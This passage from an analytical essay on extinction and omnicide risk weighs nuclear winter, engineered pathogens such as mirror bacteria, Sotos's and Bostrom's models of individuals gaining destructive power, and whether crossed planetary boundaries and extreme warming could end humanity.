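Killing 85% of a population halves it fewer than three times, but reducing 8.3 billion people to 10,000, a number chosen only for illustration, would take almost twenty halvings. The later halvings would also tend to be harder, because the survivors would be the people least affected by the bombs and the cold. They would live far from any target, in mild climates, with land or fisheries that still produced food. In the worst case, most countries would lose more than three quarters of their people, but Australia's wheat would do comparatively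 well, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how frost-resistant crops could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter, even if all its foreign trade stopped.

Lemarchand overlooks this when he equates nuclear winter with extinction. He compares it to the impact of a comet several hundred kilometres across and expects humans to die out as the dinosaurs did. The asteroid that struck at the end of the dinosaurs' age was about ten kilometres wide, so his comet would have thousands of times its volume. He also divides the number of warheads by the number needed to start a nuclear winter, and gets 230 if a hundred are enough. Such a high ratio means that governments could easily start a nuclear winter, but it doesn't make the winter 230 times as deadly.

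The famine estimate covers only two years and omits epidemics, fighting over food, and the loss of fuel and medicine. The National Academies excluded radioactive fallout from their assessment. The true toll could therefore be higher than five billion, and a damaged world would be less able to cope with later disasters. To cause extinction, though, these omitted factors would have to kill the remaining billion people, in places as different as Tasmania and Patagonia, and keep doing so after the sky had cleared, and nobody has shown how they could. Nuclear war might contribute to extinction alongside another disaster, but on present evidence it is unlikely to cause extinction alone.

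### Fewer warheads in a larger world

Nuclear arsenals have shrunk while the world has grown, which also contradicts the idea that destructive capacity must rise with human influence. Lemarchand's own figures show 70,586 warheads in 1986 and 23,360 in 2009. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the number had fallen to about 12,500 by 2023, and the United States and Russia held almost nine tenths of them.

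The power of the largest single weapon peaked even earlier. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 megatons, 500 times the yield of each weapon in Xia's worst scenario. Nobody has tested a larger one since, although engineers could have built one. Generals preferred smaller bombs that missiles could deliver accurately. The exponential rise in lethality ended, at least for nuclear weapons, because governments had no use for deadlier ones.

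So *M* depends on what governments choose to build and keep as well as on what they know how to make. The fall in warhead numbers has probably made the worst possible nuclear war less severe than it would have been in 1986, but the remaining weapons could still cause a global famine. There are about 12,000 warheads today, almost three times the 4,400 in the scenario that leaves more than five billion people without food, though not all of them are ready for use. Governments could also reverse the reductions. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has lapsed without a replacement.

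### Weapons that reproduce

Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a disease multiplies in every person it infects, so the harm need not be proportional to the amount released. Travellers can also carry it to places that no missile would target. Engineered organisms are therefore better candidates than nuclear weapons for an *M* that includes everyone.

Natural epidemics have killed large shares of populations without ending the species. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas, together with conquest and enslavement, may have killed 90% of the indigenous population over a century or more, but the survivors' descendants number in the tens of millions. To end the species, a germ would have to be extremely lethal and spread to nearly everyone, and people would have to fail to isolate themselves from it. *Extinction of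 the human species* reports no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this by itself.

Biologists might be able to make a pathogen more dangerous than any found in nature, and advances in the field may allow more people to do so. AI could speed up those advances. Published estimates of the risk differ widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that extinction from an engineered organism was extremely unlikely but could not be ruled out. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance at one in 30 for the coming century. Neither estimate can be checked against past events, and the gap between them reflects how little is known about the risk.

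In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form for its proteins and the same form for its DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune defences work largely by recognising molecular shapes, so the group thought mirror bacteria would probably evade those of humans, animals and plants. The natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably also fail to control them. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections of what the group called "unprecedented scope and scale".

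If that is right, mirror bacteria would weaken the main reason for expecting survivors. Remoteness protects people from a disease that needs human carriers, but much less from an organism that can live in soil and water and also attack crops. Scientists have so far had only theory and partial experiments to judge whether mirror bacteria could find enough food to thrive outside a laboratory, and whether every immune system would fail against them. The warning also shows that destructive capability does not rise automatically, since several of its signatories had been working towards mirror life and asked their own field to stop before anyone could build it.

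## Destructive power in more hands

When biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, few laboratories were trying to create them. A similar appeal is far less likely to succeed once thousands of people can do the work, since one person who refuses can defeat it. Growing technical capability could therefore raise the risk of omnicide even if *M*, the largest number of people that anyone could kill, stayed the same, because more people would have the means to kill that many.

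### Sotos's model

Sotos (2019), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, expresses this worry as a formula. Suppose that *E* people are each able to trigger a technology that would end civilisation, and that each of them has the same small probability *P* of doing so in any year. One person refrains for a year with probability 1 − *P*. If the *E* people act independently, the probability that all of them refrain for *y* years is

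*C*(*y*) = (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*),

and this is also the probability that civilisation lasts that long. For small *P* it is almost exactly e^(−*EPy*), so the model is the ordinary survival formula with a constant hazard rate of *EP*. The median survival time is the point at which *C*(*y*) falls to one half:

*y* = ln 2/(*EP*) ≈ 0.7/(*EP*).

If 10,000 people each have a *P* of one in ten million, the chance that a given person triggers the technology at any time in a forty-year career is about one in 250,000, so each of them is close to harmless. Together they produce a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, and the median time until someone triggers the technology is about 693 years.

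The wait is much shorter if the number of capable people keeps growing. When *E* is the number at the start and it grows at a steady rate *g*, the cumulative risk after *y* years is (*EP*/*g*)(e^(*gy*) − 1). Setting this equal to ln 2 gives

*y* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *g* ln 2/(*EP*)).

If the number of people with the ability grows by 2% a year, the median falls from 693 years to about 135, by which time some 150,000 people would have it.

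The formula could apply to any technology that individuals could use to end civilisation. Sotos also applies it to superintelligence, but his main case is biotechnology. He estimated *E* from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, where he found about 180,000 authors in genetics. With that many people and the same *P*, civilisation's median survival time is under 39 years. If *P* is a hundred times smaller, at one in a billion, the median is about 3,850 years if the number of people stays constant, but only about 220 if it grows by 2% a year. Sotos concludes that the median survival time of human civilisation is decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about psychology and society.

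People who publish genetics papers cannot end civilisation today, and nobody has shown that any individual can. The figure of 180,000 makes sense only as an estimate of how many people could do it if a technique existed that an ordinary practitioner could carry out. Even then, the estimate is rough. It includes many statisticians and doctors who publish in genetics but never grow a microbe, and it leaves out people who have the skills but don't publish. AI tools might also bring some of those skills to people with no training.

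### Cooper and the silent sky

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that seems to have room for many. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013), published six years before Sotos's paper, proposes a bleaker answer than his, which is that every civilisation destroys itself. Cooper, a mathematician, argues that any species able to build rockets also has computers and will "almost immediately" use them to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, *EP* becomes so large so quickly that no civilisation gets far beyond its first spacecraft.

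Sotos offers his model as a solution to the same puzzle. If civilisations have the same median survival time, half remain after one median, a quarter after two, and about one in 10²⁴ after 80, because 2⁸⁰ is roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴. Losses on that scale could account for what the economist Robin Hanson called the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that keeps lifeless matter from developing into civilisations that spread through space.

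The case for worrying about biotechnology has to rest on what is known about people and pathogens on Earth, because the lack of any sign of alien civilizations adds little to it. We would also see no sign of them if life seldom began, or if it seldom got beyond single cells. Cooper's explanation also requires his mechanism to work on every species, including ones whose biology and social life may have nothing in common with ours, since even one long-lived survivor might have become visible. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this sort of despair premature in 1978, in a passage that Nielsen (2023) quotes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*.

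### How much depends on success

Sotos assumes that anyone who tries will succeed, and this assumption affects the result more than any other. If only a share *q* of attempts ended civilisation, the hazard rate would be *EPq* and the median 0.7/(*EPq*). With a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt, the median would rise from 693 years to 693,000. Growth in *E* complicates this, as the table shows for an initial *E* of 10,000 people and a *P* of one in ten million.

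| Share of attempts that succeed | Median, constant *E* | Median, *E* growing 2% a year | People able to try by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 693 years | 135 years | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 6,900 years | 247 years | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 100 | 69,000 years | 362 years | 14 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693,000 years | 477 years | 140 million |

With steady growth, making success ten times less likely adds only about 115 years, because the rising number of people soon makes up for it. The bottom rows are hard to believe, since nobody expects the world to have 140 million trained geneticists, least of all if its population begins to fall this century. *E* could get that high if a technique were so simple that training no longer mattered, and it might then jump within a few years without any growth in the number of scientists.

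The formula also treats *P* as known. If *P* is instead equally likely to be zero or two in ten million, its average is still one in ten million, but the chance of surviving 693 years is 62.5% rather than the formula's 50%, because in half of the cases there is no danger. The chance of survival also rises if would-be attackers join the same group or all act in the same few years, because the same number of people then produce fewer separate occasions for disaster. However, a much-publicised attempt might inspire imitators, which would raise *P*.

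The model leaves out defence. Vaccines, better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks would lower *q*, and closer screening of laboratory staff would lower *P*. If such measures cut the hazard rate by 2% a year from an initial 0.1%, civilisation would have a 95% chance of never ending in this way. By contrast, 2% annual growth in *E* brings the median down to 135 years. The model can't determine whether *E* will grow faster than defence improves.

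Sotos estimates *L*, a term in the Drake equation, which astronomers use to work out how many civilisations might be sending signals at any one time. A civilisation drops out of that count when its transmitters stop, even if a billion people survive and their great-grandchildren build new ones. An estimate of *L* is therefore an estimate of how soon a global catastrophe might come. Omnicide is less likely than such a catastrophe, because many collapses would leave survivors, and extinction is less likely still. Cooper considers a pathogen that would kill everyone, but his conclusion assumes that somebody can design it, which would be very hard because some people live in remote places.

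### People who want everyone dead

Any value of *P* is largely a guess about motives. Most murderers want to kill particular people, and most terrorists want something from the survivors. In 2018 Torres surveyed people with the much rarer wish to destroy humanity. Some are religious believers who think the world must perish to be saved. Others want to rid nature of human beings, want to end all suffering by ending all life, or hate everyone. Eric Harris, one of the two students who carried out the Columbine school massacre in 1999, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. The Gaia Liberation Front, a tiny group known mostly for its manifesto, called for human extinction for the sake of the planet.

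These cases show that the wish exists, but not how common it is or how many of the people who express it would act on it if they could. None of the people I have just described had the means, and people who do have them seem to want other things. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and some scientists doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, an expert turned a disease into a weapon, but he posted it to a handful of addresses, and nothing suggests that he wanted to kill humanity.

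The best-documented group with both apocalyptic beliefs and a weapons programme is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s. He taught that a world war was coming and that his followers would survive it and build a new society. The group had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, a lot of money, and some trained scientists. It spent several years trying to make biological weapons and released the results in and around Tokyo, but caused no known deaths. It then put more of its effort into chemical weapons. Its nerve gas killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

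It is unclear whether Aum wanted everyone dead. Asahara prophesied enormous slaughter, and a group that means to spare only its own members could still commit omnicide. But its attacks had narrower purposes. The Matsumoto attack targeted judges who were about to rule against the movement in a land dispute, and the subway attack was meant to disrupt an expected police raid.

For a study published in 2011, Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the group and found that its programme was full of improvisation, secrecy and mistakes. Scientific education did not make up for a lack of hands-on experience with a particular organism. As a result, years of work by a rich and determined group failed to kill even one person with a disease. That is good evidence that *q* was tiny in the 1990s, but weaker evidence about the 2020s, because biological techniques have since become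 cheaper and more reliable, and a better-organised group might avoid the same errors.

The long record of peaceful research doesn't rule out a high risk. If 180,000 geneticists had been at work throughout the past twenty years, that would amount to 3.6 million person-years without a known attempt to kill everyone. At 95% confidence, this excludes values of *P* above about one in 1.2 million. If *P* were just below that limit and every attempt succeeded, Sotos's median would be under five years. A *P* of zero would fit the record just as well. Past restraint may also be a poor guide to what people would do with a technique that worked, because people have little reason to attempt something they know is impossible.

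### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

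Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could have tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, but he would have had to tell them why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. Banning the materials would have been hopeless. Sooner or later hundreds of people, out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, would each have destroyed a city.

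The hypothesis itself is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. And people's motives vary widely, so that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

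| Type | Bostrom's example | How the damage comes about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few ill-disposed people suffice |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many people each gain from an action that does slight harm, and the harms add up |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people set it off by accident |

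The strangelets in the last row are particles of an exotic kind of matter. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment creates some and they convert the whole Earth into more of the same, though physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely. Only the easy nukes depend on more people acquiring destructive power. For that type, the more destructive a weapon is, the fewer people need to be able to make it before it threatens civilisation. A weapon that destroys one city threatens civilisation only if almost anyone can get it. But Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a disease that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years, because groups like Aum would make it. That is a reasonable inference about the imagined technology, but Aum's actual record shows that such a project was far from "moderately easy"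 in the 1990s.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody should be confident that it's false. Nielsen contrasts it with what he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, the view that capabilities which make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. He suspects that many people who work on advanced technology assume this view without having examined it.

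One argument for the friendly view is that natural processes have had billions of years to produce any simple catastrophe, and the Earth is still here. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the ways matter can combine arise by chance, while someone who understands the science can look in the right place. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would have no reason to think one possible. Once they understood the chemistry, they could set the whole surface burning with a spark and a little oxygen. The example is a good reply to anyone who would rule out a black ball because nobody has seen one, but it is not evidence that the Earth has one, and Nielsen doesn't say it is.

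Most of Bostrom's argument for the hypothesis concerns disasters short of omnicide. He counts as devastation any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in the world's output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion. The worst nuclear famine would kill several times that many and still leave a billion or more survivors. He sets the threshold there because he is asking what would justify drastic policies, and a disaster needn't kill everyone to justify them. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the result is an existential catastrophe.

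To bridge the gap, he suggests that if a technology let an average person kill at least a million people, it might be roughly as likely to allow a million deaths as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Taken literally, that gives about a one-in-five chance that the technology would allow someone to kill everyone. This treats the step from a billion deaths to 8.3 billion as no harder than each earlier step, because it multiplies the toll by about the same factor. But the last billion people include those a weapon is least likely to reach, so for most technologies the chance should be lower than one in five, and perhaps far lower.

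The size of the residual is just as uncertain. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it and cannot be deterred. At exactly one in a million, there would be about 8,300 such people in the world. The danger depends on how many of them also have the ability. If researchers were as likely as anyone else to belong to the residual, a group of 180,000 would contain 0.18 such people on average, and the chance of it containing at least one would be about 16%. If the ability spread from 180,000 specialists to a billion ordinary people, about a thousand of them would be in the residual, and the danger would grow steeply.

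### Watching everyone

A vulnerable world may not be doomed, so Bostrom looks for ways to stabilise it. He sees little promise in stopping technology in general, which would be nearly impossible and might itself permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He prefers differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would also have a limited effect. If the number of malicious people needed for disaster is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six orders of magnitude, halving the number of malicious people covers only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one order. That lowers the risk by 5% to 10%, the range Bostrom gives.

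Sotos's formula, in which halving *P* halves the yearly risk, is compatible with Bostrom's result. Bostrom asks whether the disaster happens at all once the technology arrives, while the formula gives how long it takes. If the number of capable people grows by 2% a year, halving *P* from one in ten million delays the median date of the disaster by only 33 years, so the practical difference is small on that path.

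That leaves policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. Such policing might resemble Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1% of the world's output. Governance has to be global because one state that refused to watch its citizens would give attackers a place to work. Global governance would also be the only dependable protection against a safe first strike, since domestic surveillance does not stop a government from launching one.

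Such a system would have to be nearly perfect. Stopping 99 attempts in 100 has the same effect as the one-in-a-hundred success rate in the table above, giving a median of 69,000 years if *E* is constant but only 362 if it grows. The system would also catch many harmless people. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean about 830,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping the number that low would require a method that wrongly picks out only one person in 10,000, which is more accurate than any known way of predicting violence.

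Bostrom himself warns that despots could use the cameras against their opponents, a majority could impose its beliefs on everyone else, and a world government in the wrong hands might never allow an alternative. He argues that waiting is risky too, because a black ball might give only days of warning and the system would take years to build. One option is to build it and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits this would create a ready-made tool for tyranny. He doesn't say whether the protection would outweigh these dangers. A regime that nobody could ever remove would itself be an existential catastrophe, so a policy meant to prevent omnicide could cause a different permanent disaster.

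Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that anyone could exercise such powers on behalf of humanity as a whole. Governments have traditionally reserved emergency measures for direct threats, and if the possibility of future harm is enough to justify them, they have no obvious limit. The people in charge would also come from particular countries with particular interests, and Hobson and Corry fear rule by a "global security elite". Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the general problem that researchers who study extinction may recommend measures that do more harm than good. These objections are strong against building the panopticon now, when nobody has found a black ball, but they would be much weaker if somebody had. Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, likewise rejects worldwide real-time surveillance "as things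 stand".

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković raises the possibility that surveillance would increase the risk it is meant to reduce. He points out that the group of people in the apocalyptic residual can change, and that oppression may add to it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often oppression has this effect. If surveillance stopped nine attempts in ten, the number of attackers would have to grow more than tenfold for surveillance to make matters worse, and Ćirković gives no evidence of an effect that large. His point is stronger against a system that intimidates everyone but intercepts few attackers.

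He would prefer that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, and steer away from the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. The warning about mirror bacteria is an encouraging precedent, because scientists recognised a possibly catastrophic technology while it was still years away. But a detailed map would face Szilard's dilemma, since it would also show malicious people where to look. Nielsen, who calls simple and catastrophic techniques "recipes for ruin", admits that as a scientist he is strongly tempted to prove that they exist, and thinks researchers should resist that temptation.

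More modest controls avoid part of this difficulty. Bostrom recommends background checks for people who work in certain laboratories. He would also have a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. He notes that some dangerous techniques might at first be hard to use and need special equipment, and that an average person could take several years to master them. Until then, the people able to use such a technique might all work in one type of laboratory, and checking on them would be much easier than watching 8.3 billion people. Aum was even easier to find because it owned land and factories. Japanese police had evidence linking it to nerve gas months before the subway attack, and ordinary police work, done sooner, might have been enough to prevent it. Such work would offer much less protection against one person with a technique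 that needed neither a laboratory nor accomplices.

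## Environmental damage

Environmental damage comes from billions of people heating their homes, travelling and growing food. Hardly any of them mean harm, whereas a biological weapon needs somebody willing to release it. Bostrom gave this kind of danger its own type, 2b, in his list of vulnerable worlds. Deaths from it would still count towards omnicide. The damage is growing, so d*E*/d*t* is clearly positive in the notation used earlier. It is harder to determine ∂δ/∂*E*, the extra risk of omnicide from each further bit of damage.

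### The Great Acceleration

Earth scientists call the steep rise in consumption and emissions since about 1950 the Great Acceleration. Will Steffen and colleagues made the idea famous with 24 graphs that begin in 1750. Twelve show human activity, including population, energy use and fertiliser use, and twelve show changes in the environment, including carbon dioxide, temperature and the loss of tropical forest. Most rise slowly until about 1950 and then steeply. Since then, the world's population has more than tripled, primary energy use has grown about sixfold, and atmospheric carbon dioxide has risen from roughly 310 parts per million to more than 425.

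*Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025) extended the graphs to 2024. Most of the lines are still rising steeply, but a few have flattened or begun to recover, including those for sea fish catch, farmed land area and ozone loss. The graphs show humanity as a single total, and scholars dispute how to divide responsibility for the changes. The graphs also don't show how many people the changes might kill.

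### Planetary boundaries

To judge how much environmental pressure is too much, Johan Rockström and colleagues in 2009 chose nine processes that keep the Earth stable and gave each a limit, called a planetary boundary. To set a boundary, researchers pick one or two measurable quantities, called control variables, and look at how far each varied during the Holocene, the mild and steady period of the past 11,700 years in which people took up farming. They also look for feedbacks and for tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change keeps itself going. Where they can, they place the boundary at a cautious distance from the suspected danger. Sakschewski and colleagues compare boundaries to stop signs on a road that ends at a cliff whose exact position nobody knows.

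The table gives one control variable for each process, with its value for 2025. The last column gives each process's position in 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | 2025 value | Zone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | At most 350 ppm | 423 ppm | High risk |
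| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species-years | At most 10 | 100 to 1,000 | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | Mined phosphorus spread on cropland | At most 6.2 million tonnes a year | 18.2 million | High risk |
| Novel entities | Synthetic chemicals released without adequate testing | 0% | Above 0% | High risk |
| Land use | Original forest still standing | At least 75% | 59% | Increasing risk |
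| Fresh water | Land with disturbed river flow | At most 12.9% | 22.6% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of aragonite, a mineral in shells | At least 2.86 | 2.84 | Increasing risk |
| Aerosols | Difference in haze between hemispheres | At most 0.10 | 0.063 | Safe |
| Ozone layer | Average ozone, in Dobson units | At least 277 | 285.7 | Safe |

*Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (2023) found that six of the nine boundaries had been crossed. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025, and the latest assessment, Planetary Health Check (2026), again finds seven crossed. Pressure is still increasing on all seven. Carbon dioxide has reached 426 parts per million, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Årliga hälsoundersökningen gjord* (2026).

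### Why a crossed boundary is not a forecast of extinction

Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed. Sakschewski and colleagues write that crossing a boundary "does not imply immediate disaster", though it raises the risk of serious and unpredictable change. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* goes further than the framework supports. It describes the boundaries as an accepted way of thinking about existential global risks, and says that crossing them may have irreversible consequences for human survival.

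The boundaries are meant to preserve conditions like those of the Holocene. Judging by the Moroccan fossils, *Homo sapiens* lived through roughly 300,000 years of mostly colder and less stable climates before the Holocene began, so the species can survive without those conditions. But fewer than ten million people were alive at the end of that time, and they lived by hunting and gathering, whereas today's population of 8.3 billion depends on harvests. Leaving Holocene conditions therefore threatens the size of the population and the survival of states much more clearly than it threatens the species.

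The count also depends on where researchers set the boundaries. In 2025 they revised their estimate of pre-industrial ocean conditions, which tightened the acidification boundary from about 2.75 to 2.86. The oceans are becoming more acidic, but the 2025 value of 2.84 would have been on the safe side of the old boundary. The boundary for novel entities is zero, so releasing any inadequately tested chemical crosses it.

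Human extinction risk also can't be inferred from the current extinction rate, because the species now dying out tend to have small ranges, small populations or narrow diets, and humans have none of these. A rate of 100 to 1,000 extinctions per million species-years gives an average species a yearly extinction risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If humans had the same risk, it would be at least 87 times the lowest estimated upper limit on their yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

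Staying within a boundary doesn't guarantee safety either. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* describes parallel limits that also account for significant harm to people. Its safe limit for warming is 1.5°C, but its just limit is 1°C, because many vulnerable people suffer badly before the planet as a whole becomes unstable. Estimating how many people environmental damage could kill requires examining the causes of death.

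### Heat and hunger

People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Scientists measure this combination of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a damp cloth. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber argued in 2010 that nobody can survive a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C for more than several hours, and estimated that global warming of 11 to 12°C would expose most of the places where people now live to such heat. Later experiments suggest that the limit for survival is lower than 35°C.

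How likely is warming on that scale? In the long run, warming from carbon dioxide is roughly

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/280),

where *C* is the concentration in parts per million and *S*, the climate sensitivity, is the warming from each doubling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thinks *S* is likely to be between 2.5 and 4°C and very likely to be between 2 and 5°C. If the concentration keeps rising by about 3 parts per million a year, it will reach 700 in about ninety years. The formula then gives anything from 2.6 to 6.6°C, depending on *S*. Even at the top of that range, warming would be far below 11°C.

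An unexpected feedback could close the gap. Tapio Schneider and colleagues found in a 2019 model that at around 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the low clouds that shade much of the subtropical ocean could break up, adding some 8°C of warming. With *S* at 3°C, carbon dioxide alone would produce 6.6°C at that concentration, so the total would be nearly 15°C. The modellers stress how uncertain this is, and at the present rate of increase carbon dioxide would take about 290 years to reach that concentration. It could rise faster if forests and oceans, which have absorbed about half of human emissions, took up less. Miljö & Utveckling reports that uptake by land, excluding emissions from direct land-use change, has been roughly flat since 2000.

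Hunger would kill people at much lower temperatures. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Andrew Hultgren and colleagues, 2025) uses records of six staple crops to estimate how warming affects yields once farmers adjust. Each degree Celsius of warming reduces food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. If the loss grew in proportion, 5°C of warming would reduce production by 22% of recommended consumption, a far smaller loss than in the worst nuclear winter. Warming also takes decades, which gives people time to breed new crops, move farms and feed less grain to animals.

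A sudden change in ocean currents would leave less time to respond. Melting ice could weaken or shut down the Atlantic circulation that carries heat north, and a 2021 OECD analysis suggested that this, on top of 2.5°C of warming, could remove about half of the land suitable for wheat and maize. Hundreds of millions of people or more might starve if governments handled such a shock badly. But the remaining farmland could still feed several billion people, so a famine of this kind could be a global catastrophe but would not lead to omnicide without some further cause.

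Estimates of deaths from warming itself are much lower. Daniel Bressler calculated in 2021 that an emissions path leading to about 4°C of warming by 2100 would cause 83 million extra deaths over the century from changes in temperature alone. That would exceed the toll of the Second World War, but it is about 1% of today's population. Causes he left out, such as famine, disease and war, could make the true figure many times higher.

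### The case for studying extreme warming

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected these worst cases. They define extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and find that IPCC reports give such temperatures little attention relative to their likelihood. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Kemp and colleagues also note that about 30 million people live where the average temperature is above 29°C, and that two billion could by 2070 if both population and emissions grow quickly.

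Kemp and colleagues give several reasons to think that climate change could do more damage than the usual estimates suggest. It contributed to earlier mass extinctions. Its effects may interact, so that a society already weakened by drought copes badly with an epidemic or a war. It could also hinder recovery from some other disaster. They want researchers to study how warming could cause mass extinctions and mass deaths, and how its effects could spread through fragile societies and combine with other dangers. They set thresholds for this work at the deaths of 10% and 25% of the world's people, and even the higher one would leave more than six billion alive.

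Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied in the same journal that climate research already relies too heavily on implausibly high emissions, and that overstating a catastrophe can mislead as much as understating it. Many published scenarios do assume implausibly high emissions. But lower emissions don't remove the uncertainty about *S*, the clouds or the carbon sinks, and *Climate Endgame* doesn't claim that extinction is probable. It makes a good case for research but provides little evidence about the size of the risk.

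The philosopher Toby Ord concludes in *The Precipice* (2020) that even after 20°C of warming, many coastal and upland areas would never pass the lethal limit of heat and humidity. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in 1,000 over the next century, and gives the same figure for all other environmental damage. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that even 15°C of warming would leave most regions below the temperatures that kill crops, so he also thinks the direct risk of extinction is very low. He worries more that burning all the easily reached coal would leave survivors of some other collapse without fuel to rebuild industry.

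Crops can fail well below lethal temperatures, and a place with bearable heat may still lack water, trade or government. Ord and MacAskill have therefore shown less about whether civilisation would survive than about whether the species would. To show a risk of omnicide, however, their opponents have to explain what would kill people in the coolest and best-watered places, and nobody has yet done so.

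*Planetary Solvency* (2025), by the British Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and scientists at the University of Exeter, gives a much higher death toll. Its most severe category combines warming of at least 3°C by 2050 with more than four billion deaths. The death toll defines a level on a risk scale and does not come from a model of how people would die. Current policies also imply far less warming by 2050. If the death toll were correct, about half of humanity would survive.

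### Ecological loss

People depend on other species for pollination, fertile soil, clean water and much else, but even severe losses of species might not cause human extinction. Losing every animal pollinator would be among the worst of these losses. Matthew Smith and colleagues estimated in 2015 that it would cause about 1.4 million extra deaths a year, mostly because people would eat fewer fruits, vegetables, nuts and seeds. Wheat, rice and maize would still set seed, because they rely on wind or pollinate themselves. Coral reefs are already in severe trouble, and the *Global Tipping Points Report* (2025) put their tipping point at about 1.2°C of warming, which the world has passed. Their loss would devastate many coastal communities, but the world gets very little of its food from wild sea fish.

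Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, noted growing scepticism about the evidence that biodiversity loss poses an existential risk to humans. They thought civilisation would survive unless the loss reached an unlikely extreme, such as 90% of biodiversity. They took three other planetary boundaries more seriously: climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification. All three affect food or water, can become self-reinforcing, and may do much of their harm after a long delay, when it is too late to reverse the cause.

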